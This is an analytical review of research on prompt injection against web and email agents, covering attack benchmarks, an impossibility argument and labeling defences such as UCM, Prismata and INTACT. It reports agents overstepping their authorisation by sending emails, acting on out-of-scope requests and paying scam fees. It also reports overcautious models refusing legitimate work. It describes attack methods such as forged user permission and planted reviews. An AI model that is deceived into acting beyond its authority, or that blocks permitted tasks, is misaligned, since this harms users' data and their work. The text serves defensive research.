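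AgentDojo has few instructions of that kind, so it makes this approach seem to have little downside. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 shopping, programming and household tasks that each depend on at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, except for MetaSecAlign, a retrained Llama model.

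| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| CaMeL (plan fixed in advance) | 0% | 0% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard stopped the attacks by blocking nearly everything. CaMeL failed because these tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. MetaSecAlign offered the best balance. The Llama model it was built from completed only 10% of the tasks. Li and colleagues used a single, openly worded attack, so MetaSecAlign's 9% is weak evidence of how it would handle subtler ones.

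Training can also make a model too cautious. In an example from *RAISED* (2026), a user authorises an agent to change a password and tells it to finish the job alone. The original model finds the verification code with its tools and completes the change. A model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code. Its training had discouraged it from following directions in tool results and had given it much less practice at following legitimate ones. A model trained with the method that *RAISED* proposes completed the tasks where the other methods failed, so at least some of this overcaution is avoidable.

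### The argument, premise by premise

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian claim that a better filter or better training can't remove the problem entirely. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For an action that would normally be improper, an attacker can make a false claim that would make it proper if it were true. The dishonest seller claims to need Maya's bank details for a refund.
2. The agent can't tell the false claim from a true one when it has to decide.
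3. If the agent's rule is to accept such claims, it will carry out some attacks. If its rule is to reject them, it will block some legitimate requests.
4. Therefore no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some proper disclosures.

A deceptive request can contain a false claim about a fact, such as who sent a message or what the user agreed to, or about the consequences of refusing. For example, a sender might say that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting today. Confirming serves the user's interests if that is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely.

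The researchers call this argument informal. The November 2026 version of their paper also proves a narrower result. Take two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same information, including the results of any checks it has made. In one, the action is proper, and in the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance. Because the agent can't distinguish them, it must act with the same probability, $p$, in both. Its two chances of error then add up to one:

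$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts on the deceptive request}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the proper request}} = 1$$

At least one of these chances must be 50% or more. For example, an agent that always answers the seller's email makes no mistakes with honest sellers but is always deceived by dishonest ones.

The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't establish that every deployment has them. They add that a trustworthy check can tell the two situations apart, and the result then no longer applies. The dispute is therefore mostly about the second premise and how often it is true in practice.

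### What the experiments support

The first experiment used pairs of work emails. The attack version included a clause falsely claiming that the user, a manager or a company policy had already authorised the agent to reply. The harmless version had a neutral clause instead, such as an invitation to have the agent confirm. The user's request also differed. The user had asked only for something like a summary in the attack version, but had asked the agent to send replies in the harmless one.

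Injection classifiers could not tell the two versions apart, with AUROC scores from 0.43 to 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that scored below 0.5 tended to rate the harmless emails as more suspicious.

The design made a low score likely. The researchers required both versions to have nearly the same length, tone and vocabulary, and wanted the attacks to be good enough to fool a careful human reader. Whether a reply was proper also depended on the user's request, and a filter that scans only incoming email has no access to that request. The result is good evidence against relying on such filters, but it doesn't show that an agent with access to the request must fail.

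MetaSecAlign wrongly sent emails more often than the model it was built from. Its training targets commands hidden in content, but the emails it read made claims instead. That may explain why the training didn't help, but not why it made the model worse.

In the second experiment, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which its user had not authorised to send anything. After each failure, a judge explained what had gone wrong, and the attacker revised the email. The attacker had three separate runs at each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per run. The original emails had succeeded in 0.67% of cases, and the adaptive attack in 96.7%.

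The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so persistence was only part of the reason for the attacker's success. The most common method was to make the permission appear to come from something the user had said earlier. In its recorded reasoning, the agent identified a plain version of the claim as an injection, but accepted a forged version as the user's words. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

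An attack counted as successful if the agent sent any email, and many of the scenarios involved routine confirmations, so 96.7% isn't the rate at which an agent would reveal a login code. The assistant's instructions also told it to send an email without asking whenever it judged that appropriate.

Attacks that used only persuasion, without inventing permission, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79% of the time on the older GPT-5.2, but the researchers treat that figure as exploratory because the attacking model kept inventing permission despite the rule against it.

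Two further experiments involved no deception. In one, a colleague's email thread contained two requests. The user had authorised the first, such as creating a ticket, but not the second, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 carried out the second request in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

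In the other case, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later made a different kind. With no history of earlier requests, the three models tested carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of these out-of-scope requests. After the agent had handled up to ten permitted requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

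These last two results are worrying, but they don't support the impossibility argument. Clearer instructions or more history greatly reduced the errors in several models, which could not happen if proper and improper requests were indistinguishable. The agents either misjudged information they had or lacked information they could easily have been given.

### Deception that an agent could have noticed

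Agents sometimes fall for consumer fraud too. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and had agents running six recent models do ordinary tasks on them. Each site displayed a sign of the fraud before the final step, such as a rental deposit that would not count towards the rent. Depending on the model, agents still took the final step on 11% to 35% of the sites.

When the researchers instead asked the same models whether each site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. In a test with three of the models, a one-sentence warning to check before paying or sharing details cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points and the completion rate for errands on legitimate sites by only 3 points.

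On these sites, agents could become much safer without refusing many proper requests. However, the test made scams easier to detect, because a visible warning sign always distinguished them from honest sites. A careful fraudster would leave no such sign, and the argument about indistinguishable requests would then apply.

Agents also went ahead far more often with scams that asked for a payment (28%) than with those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a digital wallet (2%). Maya's agent might therefore refuse to give the seller her login code but agree to pay an invented return fee. In 45% of successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. It usually justified going ahead by treating the user's original request as consent to whatever terms the site had added.

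### Can the agent check the claim?

Contrary to the second premise, an agent can often verify what it reads when the task is shopping. Maya's agent can open the shop's site at its known address and look up the order, where any refund the shop has approved should appear. A thief can't change that page by writing to her mailbox.

The table lists claims that might arise in her return, with a possible check for each.

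| Claim | Possible check | What the check can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has approved the refund | The order page in Maya's account | Whether the seller needs more information from her |
| The message comes from the shop | A digital signature tied to the shop's domain | Whether the person who wrote it is honest |
| Maya has already agreed | The harness's record of her requests, and her sent mail | What she agreed to by phone |
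| The courier needs her phone number | The courier's own booking page | What the seller will do with the number |

The third row matters most for the 96.7% result, because the attacks in that experiment relied heavily on invented permission. The harness has access to what Maya has typed to her agent, so fixed code can prevent any quotation in an incoming email from being treated as her instruction. *AGATE* (2026) describes a system built on this principle, in which permission comes only from grants declared in advance and never from text the agent reads. Such a rule would block some genuine requests, such as one Maya had agreed to by phone, but she could quickly confirm those to her agent.

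An agent may still need a fact from an untrusted email, such as a reference number for the return. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proposes releasing a single checked value. The software ties that exact value to one field of one action, and the release expires. The seller's email could then supply the reference number for the return form, but it couldn't determine where the agent sends Maya's bank details.

Other proposals would attach evidence to agents' claims. In *PCM* (2026), a message between two agents carries signed entries from a log that neither agent can write to, and the receiver's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. The paper uses a refund request as an example. In Maya's case, the shop's agent could prove that the shop's system had recorded her refund. An agent's unsupported assurance is much weaker evidence because, as *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*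 (2026) points out, an attacker who can plant text in an agent's context can also make the agent give a false assurance.

The result of a check also has to stay attached to the claim. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave 11 models a series of risky actions to approve or refuse, each with a note claiming that someone had authorised the action. When the note marked the claim as unverified, Llama 3.1 8B approved 5% of the actions and Qwen2.5 14B approved 9%. Without that label, they approved 60% and 98%. Even without an attack, models lost the label's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, when they compressed such notes for storage in memory.

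Most of these models are small and old, but web agents also work from their own condensed notes, so they could easily have the same problem. Telling the models to reject unverified claims solved the problem for two of them, made it worse for a third, and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the status as separate data that the approving software reads directly.

Verification therefore weakens the second premise considerably but doesn't refute it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each method covers only some claims, and an attacker can keep inventing others. A real marketplace seller would pass every identity check and might still misuse Maya's bank details. Verification also helps only if the agent does it. When Wu and colleagues allowed two of the models in their scam test to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs. The harness should enforce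 important checks, because a model may not run them on its own.

### Agents that can ask

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian limit their conclusion to fully autonomous agents, and they list consulting the user as one way to resolve the uncertainty. In one of their recorded attacks, the assistant drafted the reply the attacker wanted, then asked the user whether to send it, and the judge counted the attack as failed. In AgentDyn, Li and colleagues also discouraged questions. They told their agents to finish every task without confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask completed fewer tasks. Both sets of results therefore overstate the problem for a product that is allowed to ask the user.

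Asking the user helps most when she knows something the agent doesn't. Maya, for example, knows whether she promised the seller her phone number. She may not know whether the seller is honest, in which case she can't tell a proper request from a deceptive one any better than her agent can. But she can phone the shop or decide to accept the risk herself, and she is no worse off than if she had read the email without an agent.

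Asking the user for clarification can also give an attacker an opening. *ASPI* (2026) tested ten models in 728 scenarios and found that agents were substantially more vulnerable to injection after stopping to ask for clarification. Part of the increase came from the channel that carried the answer, because the agent had asked for the content it received there. The harness should therefore accept answers only from the user's own window, never from a web page or an email. The rest came from a change in how the models treated incoming content after asking, which a secure window might not fix.

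### How much a wrong refusal costs

The proof treats a blocked refund and a stolen bank account as one error each, although they are far from equally harmful. Suppose that a share $q$ of the requests an agent can't tell apart are deceptive. If $C_{leak}$ is the harm from obeying a deceptive request and $C_{block}$ is the harm from refusing a proper one, refusing is the better rule when

$$q \times C_{leak} > (1-q) \times C_{block}$$

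If having her bank details stolen would be 100 times as bad for Maya as a delayed refund, her agent should refuse to share them when more than about one in 100 requests for them is deceptive. It should always refuse to share a login code, because a seller has no proper use for one. It should probably give a courier her phone number if asked. No fixed rule can prevent every error, but a separate rule for each kind of data can prevent most of the serious errors.

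The option to override lowers $C_{block}$ further, since Maya then needs only a moment to deal with a refusal. This works as long as refusals are rare, and a strict rule can make them common. *CARI* (2026) tested coding agents with matched pairs of malicious and harmless requests. With a general warning about misleading content, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 94.7% of the malicious requests and all the harmless ones. With a stricter policy written with the attack in mind, it carried out 6.0% of the malicious requests but only 60.7% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 mini's rate on harmless requests fell further, from 88.7% to 20.7%.

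The scam warning reduced legitimate work by 3 percentage points, and this policy reduced it by 39. If Maya gave her agent ten errands a day, it would interrupt her about twice a week at the first rate and about four times a day at the second. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the second rate would make approval fatigue likely.

OpenAI accepts much of the pessimistic case. According to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), spotting a well-made attack amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company responds by limiting what a successful lie can achieve, much as an employer caps the refunds a customer-service worker can give. This reduces the harm when an agent is deceived, but leaves open whether it can recognise deception.

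### What would settle the dispute

The argument applies to some tasks more than others. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. The user may specify everything, have the agent find a detail such as an amount in a document, or let the content determine the action, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o mini protected by the PIGuard filter, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. An attack on an open task can look like ordinary information, so a filter that looks for commands misses it.

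Three systems that restrict the agent's actions from outside, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task without having to recognise most of the lies. Maya's original errand leaves only the order number open, whereas "See the return through" lets what the seller writes determine much more of what the agent does.

A decisive test would start with a representative sample of the errands people give their agents. Researchers would count how many errands depend on a third party's claim, and how many of those claims the agent could check against account records, signatures or the user's own messages. They would then run adaptive attacks on an agent allowed to make those checks and ask its user questions. The test would have to report leaks, wrongly refused requests and questions per errand together, because a system can improve any one of them by making the others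 worse.

The impossibility argument would still be correct but would hardly matter to consumers if such an agent leaked almost nothing and asked only a few questions a week. It would matter in practice if leaks stayed common, or if the agent could prevent them only by asking constantly. Which of these happens will probably depend on whom the user is dealing with. An agent can consult the records that large shops, banks and airlines keep, but a private landlord or second-hand seller often offers only their word.

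## Can protection hold across the variety of websites?

A guardrail such as SPIDES needs information about which parts of a page the seller wrote, but not about whether the seller is honest. Researchers who build a test site can label those parts themselves. On the open web, such labels are mostly missing, and websites vary too much for any simple rule to supply them.

### Why pages resist a single rule

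Several parties contribute to the shop's product page. The shop supplied the description and the return link, customers wrote the reviews, and outside companies, or third parties, may provide the adverts, the chat window and the card form. Iqbal cites the 2024 *Third Parties* chapter of the Web Almanac, a regular survey of the web. According to the chapter, third parties appear on 92% of pages, and the median site includes 66 of them among the thousand most popular sites and 27 among the top million.

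The Web Almanac's 2025 *Third Parties* chapter still found third parties on at least 90% of pages. It counted fewer per site, but some of that drop may be because more third parties now route their traffic through the site's own address, which makes them harder to detect. Third parties also load one another, so a site's operator may not know every third party on its pages.

The effect of a click also varies. Villa and Tan (2026) point out in *Prismata* that the same click command might complete a purchase, answer a review or open an advert. The command identifies only an element on the page, and the site's code determines what clicking it does.

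Pages also change as they load. In September 2026, Iqbal captured 1,270 live pages and found that third-party scripts had altered the site's own elements on 66% of them. One third party had altered another's elements on 45%. A label that was correct when the shop sent the page could be wrong by the time Maya's agent reads it.

### Going by origin

Labels based on origin need no work from anyone, and both SOPGuard and Chrome's plan to hide frames from unrelated sites rely on them. But these labels can't separate the planted review from the shop's own text. They are also wrong when a third-party script writes directly into the shop's page, because the browser attributes the result to the shop.

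To measure the second problem, Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element on the 1,270 pages. The browser's standard method wrongly assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, including about nine in ten of those that accept text or can submit a form. Third-party scripts had created most of the misassigned elements. The site had created the others, and a third party had then altered them, perhaps only by attaching code to detect clicks. An agent that trusted everything from the shop's origin could therefore type Maya's address into an advertiser's form.

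### Asking the site operator

SPIDES leaves the labelling to the shop's operator, who knows which parts of the shop's pages hold customers' text. Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), which SPIDES outperformed on MicroNet, does the same. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) explains how UCM works.

The operator marks each part of a page that it can't vouch for. Before the agent sees the page, UCM replaces each marked part with a numbered placeholder. To learn about a hidden part, the agent asks an isolated model a question and specifies the kind of answer it wants: yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a short list. As with FIDES, such short answers leave almost no room for an injection. The agent can ask about each part at most five times, which makes it hard to spell out hidden text letter by letter.

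Maya's order number could get through if it were all digits, but if it contained letters, it would count as free text, which UCM releases only with the user's approval.

On ten purpose-built sites, including a bank, a shop and a mailbox, three models completed about as many of the 100 tasks with UCM as without it. UCM raised the cost of a typical task by 5% to 84%. On a working copy of GitLab, agents using UCM failed some tasks that needed free text, such as a contributor's name, but they matched agents without UCM once a user could approve the text.

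UCM places no limit on where an agent sends private data, so it does little to prevent oversharing. An attacker can also make the isolated model give a false answer. Nikolić and colleagues describe an agent that looks for the right project in a hidden list by asking the isolated model about each entry in turn. If an attacker's project gets the model to answer "yes", the agent changes the wrong project. In Maya's mailbox, a stranger's email could pass for the shop's in the same way.

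UCM also needs complete labels. The researchers planted 12 attacks on GitLab against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a written warning to the agent, and never with UCM. When they left one element unmarked, attacks succeeded 6% of the time even with UCM.

That element contained the injection, so the test shows the effect of a badly placed mistake rather than a typical one. But the attacks were fairly weak, since most failed even with no defence. A stronger attack through the same gap would probably succeed more often.

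### Asking a model

Many operators will never label their pages, so Nikolić and colleagues also tried having a model label them. To protect the model from injections, they removed all the text from each page and left only its structure, including the names that programmers give to its parts. When checked against handwritten labels, the model missed no kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. These are good results for a model that can't read the text, but a single missed element can undermine the defence.

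Prismata tries to limit the effect of such mistakes. HTML nests elements inside one another like folders, so every button has a path that leads down to it from the top of the page. Villa and Tan use those paths as follows:

1. For each button, link or field, a model sees the user's task and the path to that element, but nothing else on the page. It decides whether the task needs the element.
2. Working down from the top, a model labels each element by author before it sees what is inside. The author may be the site's developer, a user, a seller who lists goods there or an outsider such as an advertiser. Once the model reaches a clue such as the heading "Reviews", everything below gets the same label. An element can never have more privileges than the one that contains it.
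3. Another model, which sees only the task, decides which kinds of author the task requires.
4. Fixed code removes content by all other authors, applies the stricter of the permissions from steps 1 and 2, and blocks any action that exceeds them.

Returning an item doesn't require reading customer reviews or posting a public question, so Prismata should remove the planted review and disable the question box. Maya's mailbox is harder because the agent has to click an inbox row to open the shop's email, and Prismata would probably make the rows read-only because they contain strangers' text. Villa and Tan leave tasks that need full access to untrusted content for future work.

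Researchers tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, using three kinds of pop-up designed to get the agent to click. The average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. This small drop is weak evidence that the guardrail doesn't get in the way, because the agent failed about 70% of its tasks even without it.

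The researchers also checked whether real pages have the structure that Prismata needs. Using two models, they found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content in 5,664 pages. Only 1,086 lay on the path to something an agent could click or fill in, and only 94 of those, about 0.1% of all the pieces found, had no heading or other clue before them.

An attacker, however, can look for a site with this weakness rather than choosing a spot at random. The 94 cases are almost 9% of the 1,086 in which untrusted text could influence a decision about an action. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which should do little harm on a well-built site.

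### Recording who wrote what

Before a page loads, Iqbal's own system, INTACT, adds code that records which script creates or changes each element, so it doesn't need an operator's labels or a model's guess about authorship. INTACT treats an element as third-party if the script comes from another company's domain or can't be identified. It also uses the rules of HTML to determine what each element can do. For example, a link can open a page, but a plain heading can't do anything, whatever its wording.

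The model then plans the task one element at a time. INTACT splits the page into chunks, and the model picks the one that best fits the task. For each element in that chunk, the model receives the user's request, that element and a list of the kinds of step chosen so far, but no text from any other element. The harness carries out a step only if the element allows it, and asks the user first if the element is third-party. A note in an advert can't make the agent click the shop's "Buy" button, because the model doesn't receive the note when it decides about the button.

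To test INTACT, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 captured pages and told the model to obey any injected instructions, as if an attacker had already fooled it. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. Only 12.8% got through INTACT's planner, and those could at most trigger a request for the user's consent.

Of those 140 attacks, 132 used the attacker's own text box or button. A button marked "Continue" looks like the next step of a form when seen alone. The planner never copied the page's data into the attacker's box, because it hadn't seen the data when it reached the box.

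Requests for consent should be rare in ordinary use. INTACT would have made no requests on 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks, and about half of the rest involved cookie notices.

For 3.7% of tasks, an AI judge approved the conventional planner's plan but not INTACT's. The true share of tasks that INTACT disrupts could be higher, because the judge was the same model as the planner, its verdicts were inconclusive for roughly a third of the plans, and nobody carried out the plans. Planning with INTACT also took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds.

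INTACT doesn't defend against hostile site operators and trusts whatever the site's own server sends. If the shop's server delivers customer reviews along with the page, INTACT treats the planted review as the shop's own text. The review still couldn't influence what the agent does with the question box, but the agent could follow a link inside the review without Maya's consent.

It also leaves out attacks that span several pages, and Maya's errand spans two sites. When the model fills in the return form, it has only her request and the form field, so it can't get the order number from her mailbox. The isolation that keeps her login code out of the question box would also prevent the transfer she asked for, unless she typed the order number into her request.

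INTACT's records could be wrong too, because the recording code runs alongside the page's own scripts. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that a hostile script can easily fake such evidence of identity, so the browser itself has to provide it. Iqbal assumes that scripts don't tamper with the recorder, and suggests moving it into the browser so that this assumption is no longer needed.

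Even a perfect record wouldn't show whom the shop trusts. Lee and colleagues studied WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. They labelled each tool based on who had registered it and how it behaved. But any script on the page could register a tool, so hostile tools also got trusted labels. With the labels alone, 71 of 80 injections hidden in tool descriptions succeeded, compared with 69 with no defence. They conclude that a site has to declare which of its scripts are trusted. With INTACT, the user has to decide instead, but Maya is unlikely to know which outside companies the shop relies on.

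### What each source of labels misses

On the shop's page, the four sources of labels would differ as follows:

| Source of labels | Separates reviews from the shop's text? | Identifies content added by third-party scripts? | Needs work from the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin alone (SOPGuard) | No | Only inside frames from other sites | No |
| Site operator (SPIDES, UCM) | Yes | Only where the shop expected it | Yes |
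| Model (Prismata) | Usually, if the page's structure gives a clue | Usually, if the page's structure gives a clue | No |
| Browser's record of scripts (INTACT) | Not if the shop's server sends them | Yes | No |

Operator labels and browser records would work well together, since the shop could mark its customers' text while the browser tracked third-party scripts. A model could label the sites whose operators do nothing, and the agent would have tighter limits on what it may do there. But the browser's record misses text like the planted review, so the most reliable protection against that review still depends on the shop.

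### Would operators label their pages?

Labeling a site seems to take modest work. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Zverev and colleagues compare labels to the markup that makes pages accessible to screen readers, which many sites already provide. OpenAI asked site operators to add such markup so Atlas could use their pages more reliably, and Nikolić and colleagues see trust labels as a natural extension. They also note that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic, so labels on a small number of sites could protect a lot of browsing.

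The shop has less incentive to add trust labels than accessibility markup. The markup helps an agent buy things from the shop, but the labels hide reviews and adverts from the agent, which a shop that earns money from adverts may not want. The shop would also have to maintain the labels through every redesign, even though Maya would suffer most of the harm if someone stole the login code for her bank.

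Earlier security standards have spread slowly. Content Security Policy, which researchers described in 2010, lets a site tell the browser which scripts it may run. CentralCSP's *State of the Web* cites a finding that only 21.9% of mobile home pages had such a policy in 2025. Many policies are also weak. Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026) examined 170,057 policies and found that 46.8% included a setting that undermines the policy's main protection. Trust labels could also spread slowly, and many sites that use them could leave gaps.

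*Client-Side Security Reporting*, by Report URI, draws on ten years of daily scans and reports that protections a hosting company could switch on for its customers spread steadily, while those that each site had to configure did not. This suggests that labels would spread better if the companies that supply shop software and review sections built them into their products, because small shops would then get them without doing anything.

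Systems that rely on labels also need a rule for the unlabelled parts of a page. UCM lets the agent read them, as SPIDES does on trusted sites. Treating them as untrusted would be safer, but an agent could then do very little on a partly labelled page. INTACT can treat elements whose author it can't identify as untrusted without limiting the agent as much, because it only has to ask the user before acting on them.

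Agents that read only screenshots are a further obstacle. SPIDES and Prismata filter a text version of the page, which doesn't protect an agent that sees only an image. UCM covers up untrusted parts on the page itself, and Nikolić and colleagues tested it with agents that work from screenshots. Villa and Tan think their labels could be applied to screenshots, but they haven't tested this. INTACT would be harder to adapt because it depends on giving the model one element's code at a time.

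### From test sites to live sites

Most of these results come from sites that researchers built or copied. Such sites usually lack the live adverts and outside scripts that make authorship hard to establish. The UCM researchers also wrote their own labels, as did the SPIDES researchers.

The number of sites tested also matters. If a guardrail fails on one site in ten, it would still pass on every site in about one in twenty random samples of 28 sites, since $0.9^{28} \approx 0.05$. MicroNet has 28 sites, but they are not a random sample.

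Iqbal's pages are much more like the ones an agent would encounter, but they are all landing pages, which seldom display anyone's private data. The selection also excluded pages with more than 2,500 visible elements, which may be among the hardest to protect. SPIDES and UCM have completed whole tasks on a few prepared sites, while INTACT has only planned tasks on single pages from many real sites.

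A convincing test would choose live sites at random after the developers had finished their guardrail, so that nobody could tune it to the sample. The sample would need to include small shops and local clinics as well as famous sites. Researchers would open accounts on each site, fill them with fake private data and give the agent complete tasks, including some that span more than one site. The labels would have to come from the people or systems that would supply them in practice, such as operators working without the researchers' help.

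The researchers couldn't responsibly post injections where other people's agents might read them, but they could insert the attacks into each page as it reached their own browser, much as Iqbal did with captured copies. They should also adapt the attacks to the guardrail. They should repeat the test a few months later, because a website redesign can break labels that used to work.

Evaluations should report how many sites have successful attacks, as well as how many attacks succeed. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that agents occasionally leak data on every site, or that they leak it every time on one site in a hundred, and attackers would soon concentrate on that site. Protection carries over to unfamiliar sites if the leak rate there stays close to the rate on the developers' own test sites, and agents still finish most tasks without asking the user much more often.
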